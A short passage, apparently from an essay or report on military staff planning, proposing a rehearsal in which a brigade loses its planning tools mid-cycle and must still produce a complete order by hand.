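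In a useful rehearsal, the brigade would lose the tools without warning halfway through a planning cycle and still have to produce a complete order by the original deadline. The staff would have to find the latest approved version of each product, work out which figures nobody had checked, and finish the plan by hand. If the staff could not do this, the brigade would need to restore some posts, train the officers it has, or accept in writing that it cannot plan without the network.
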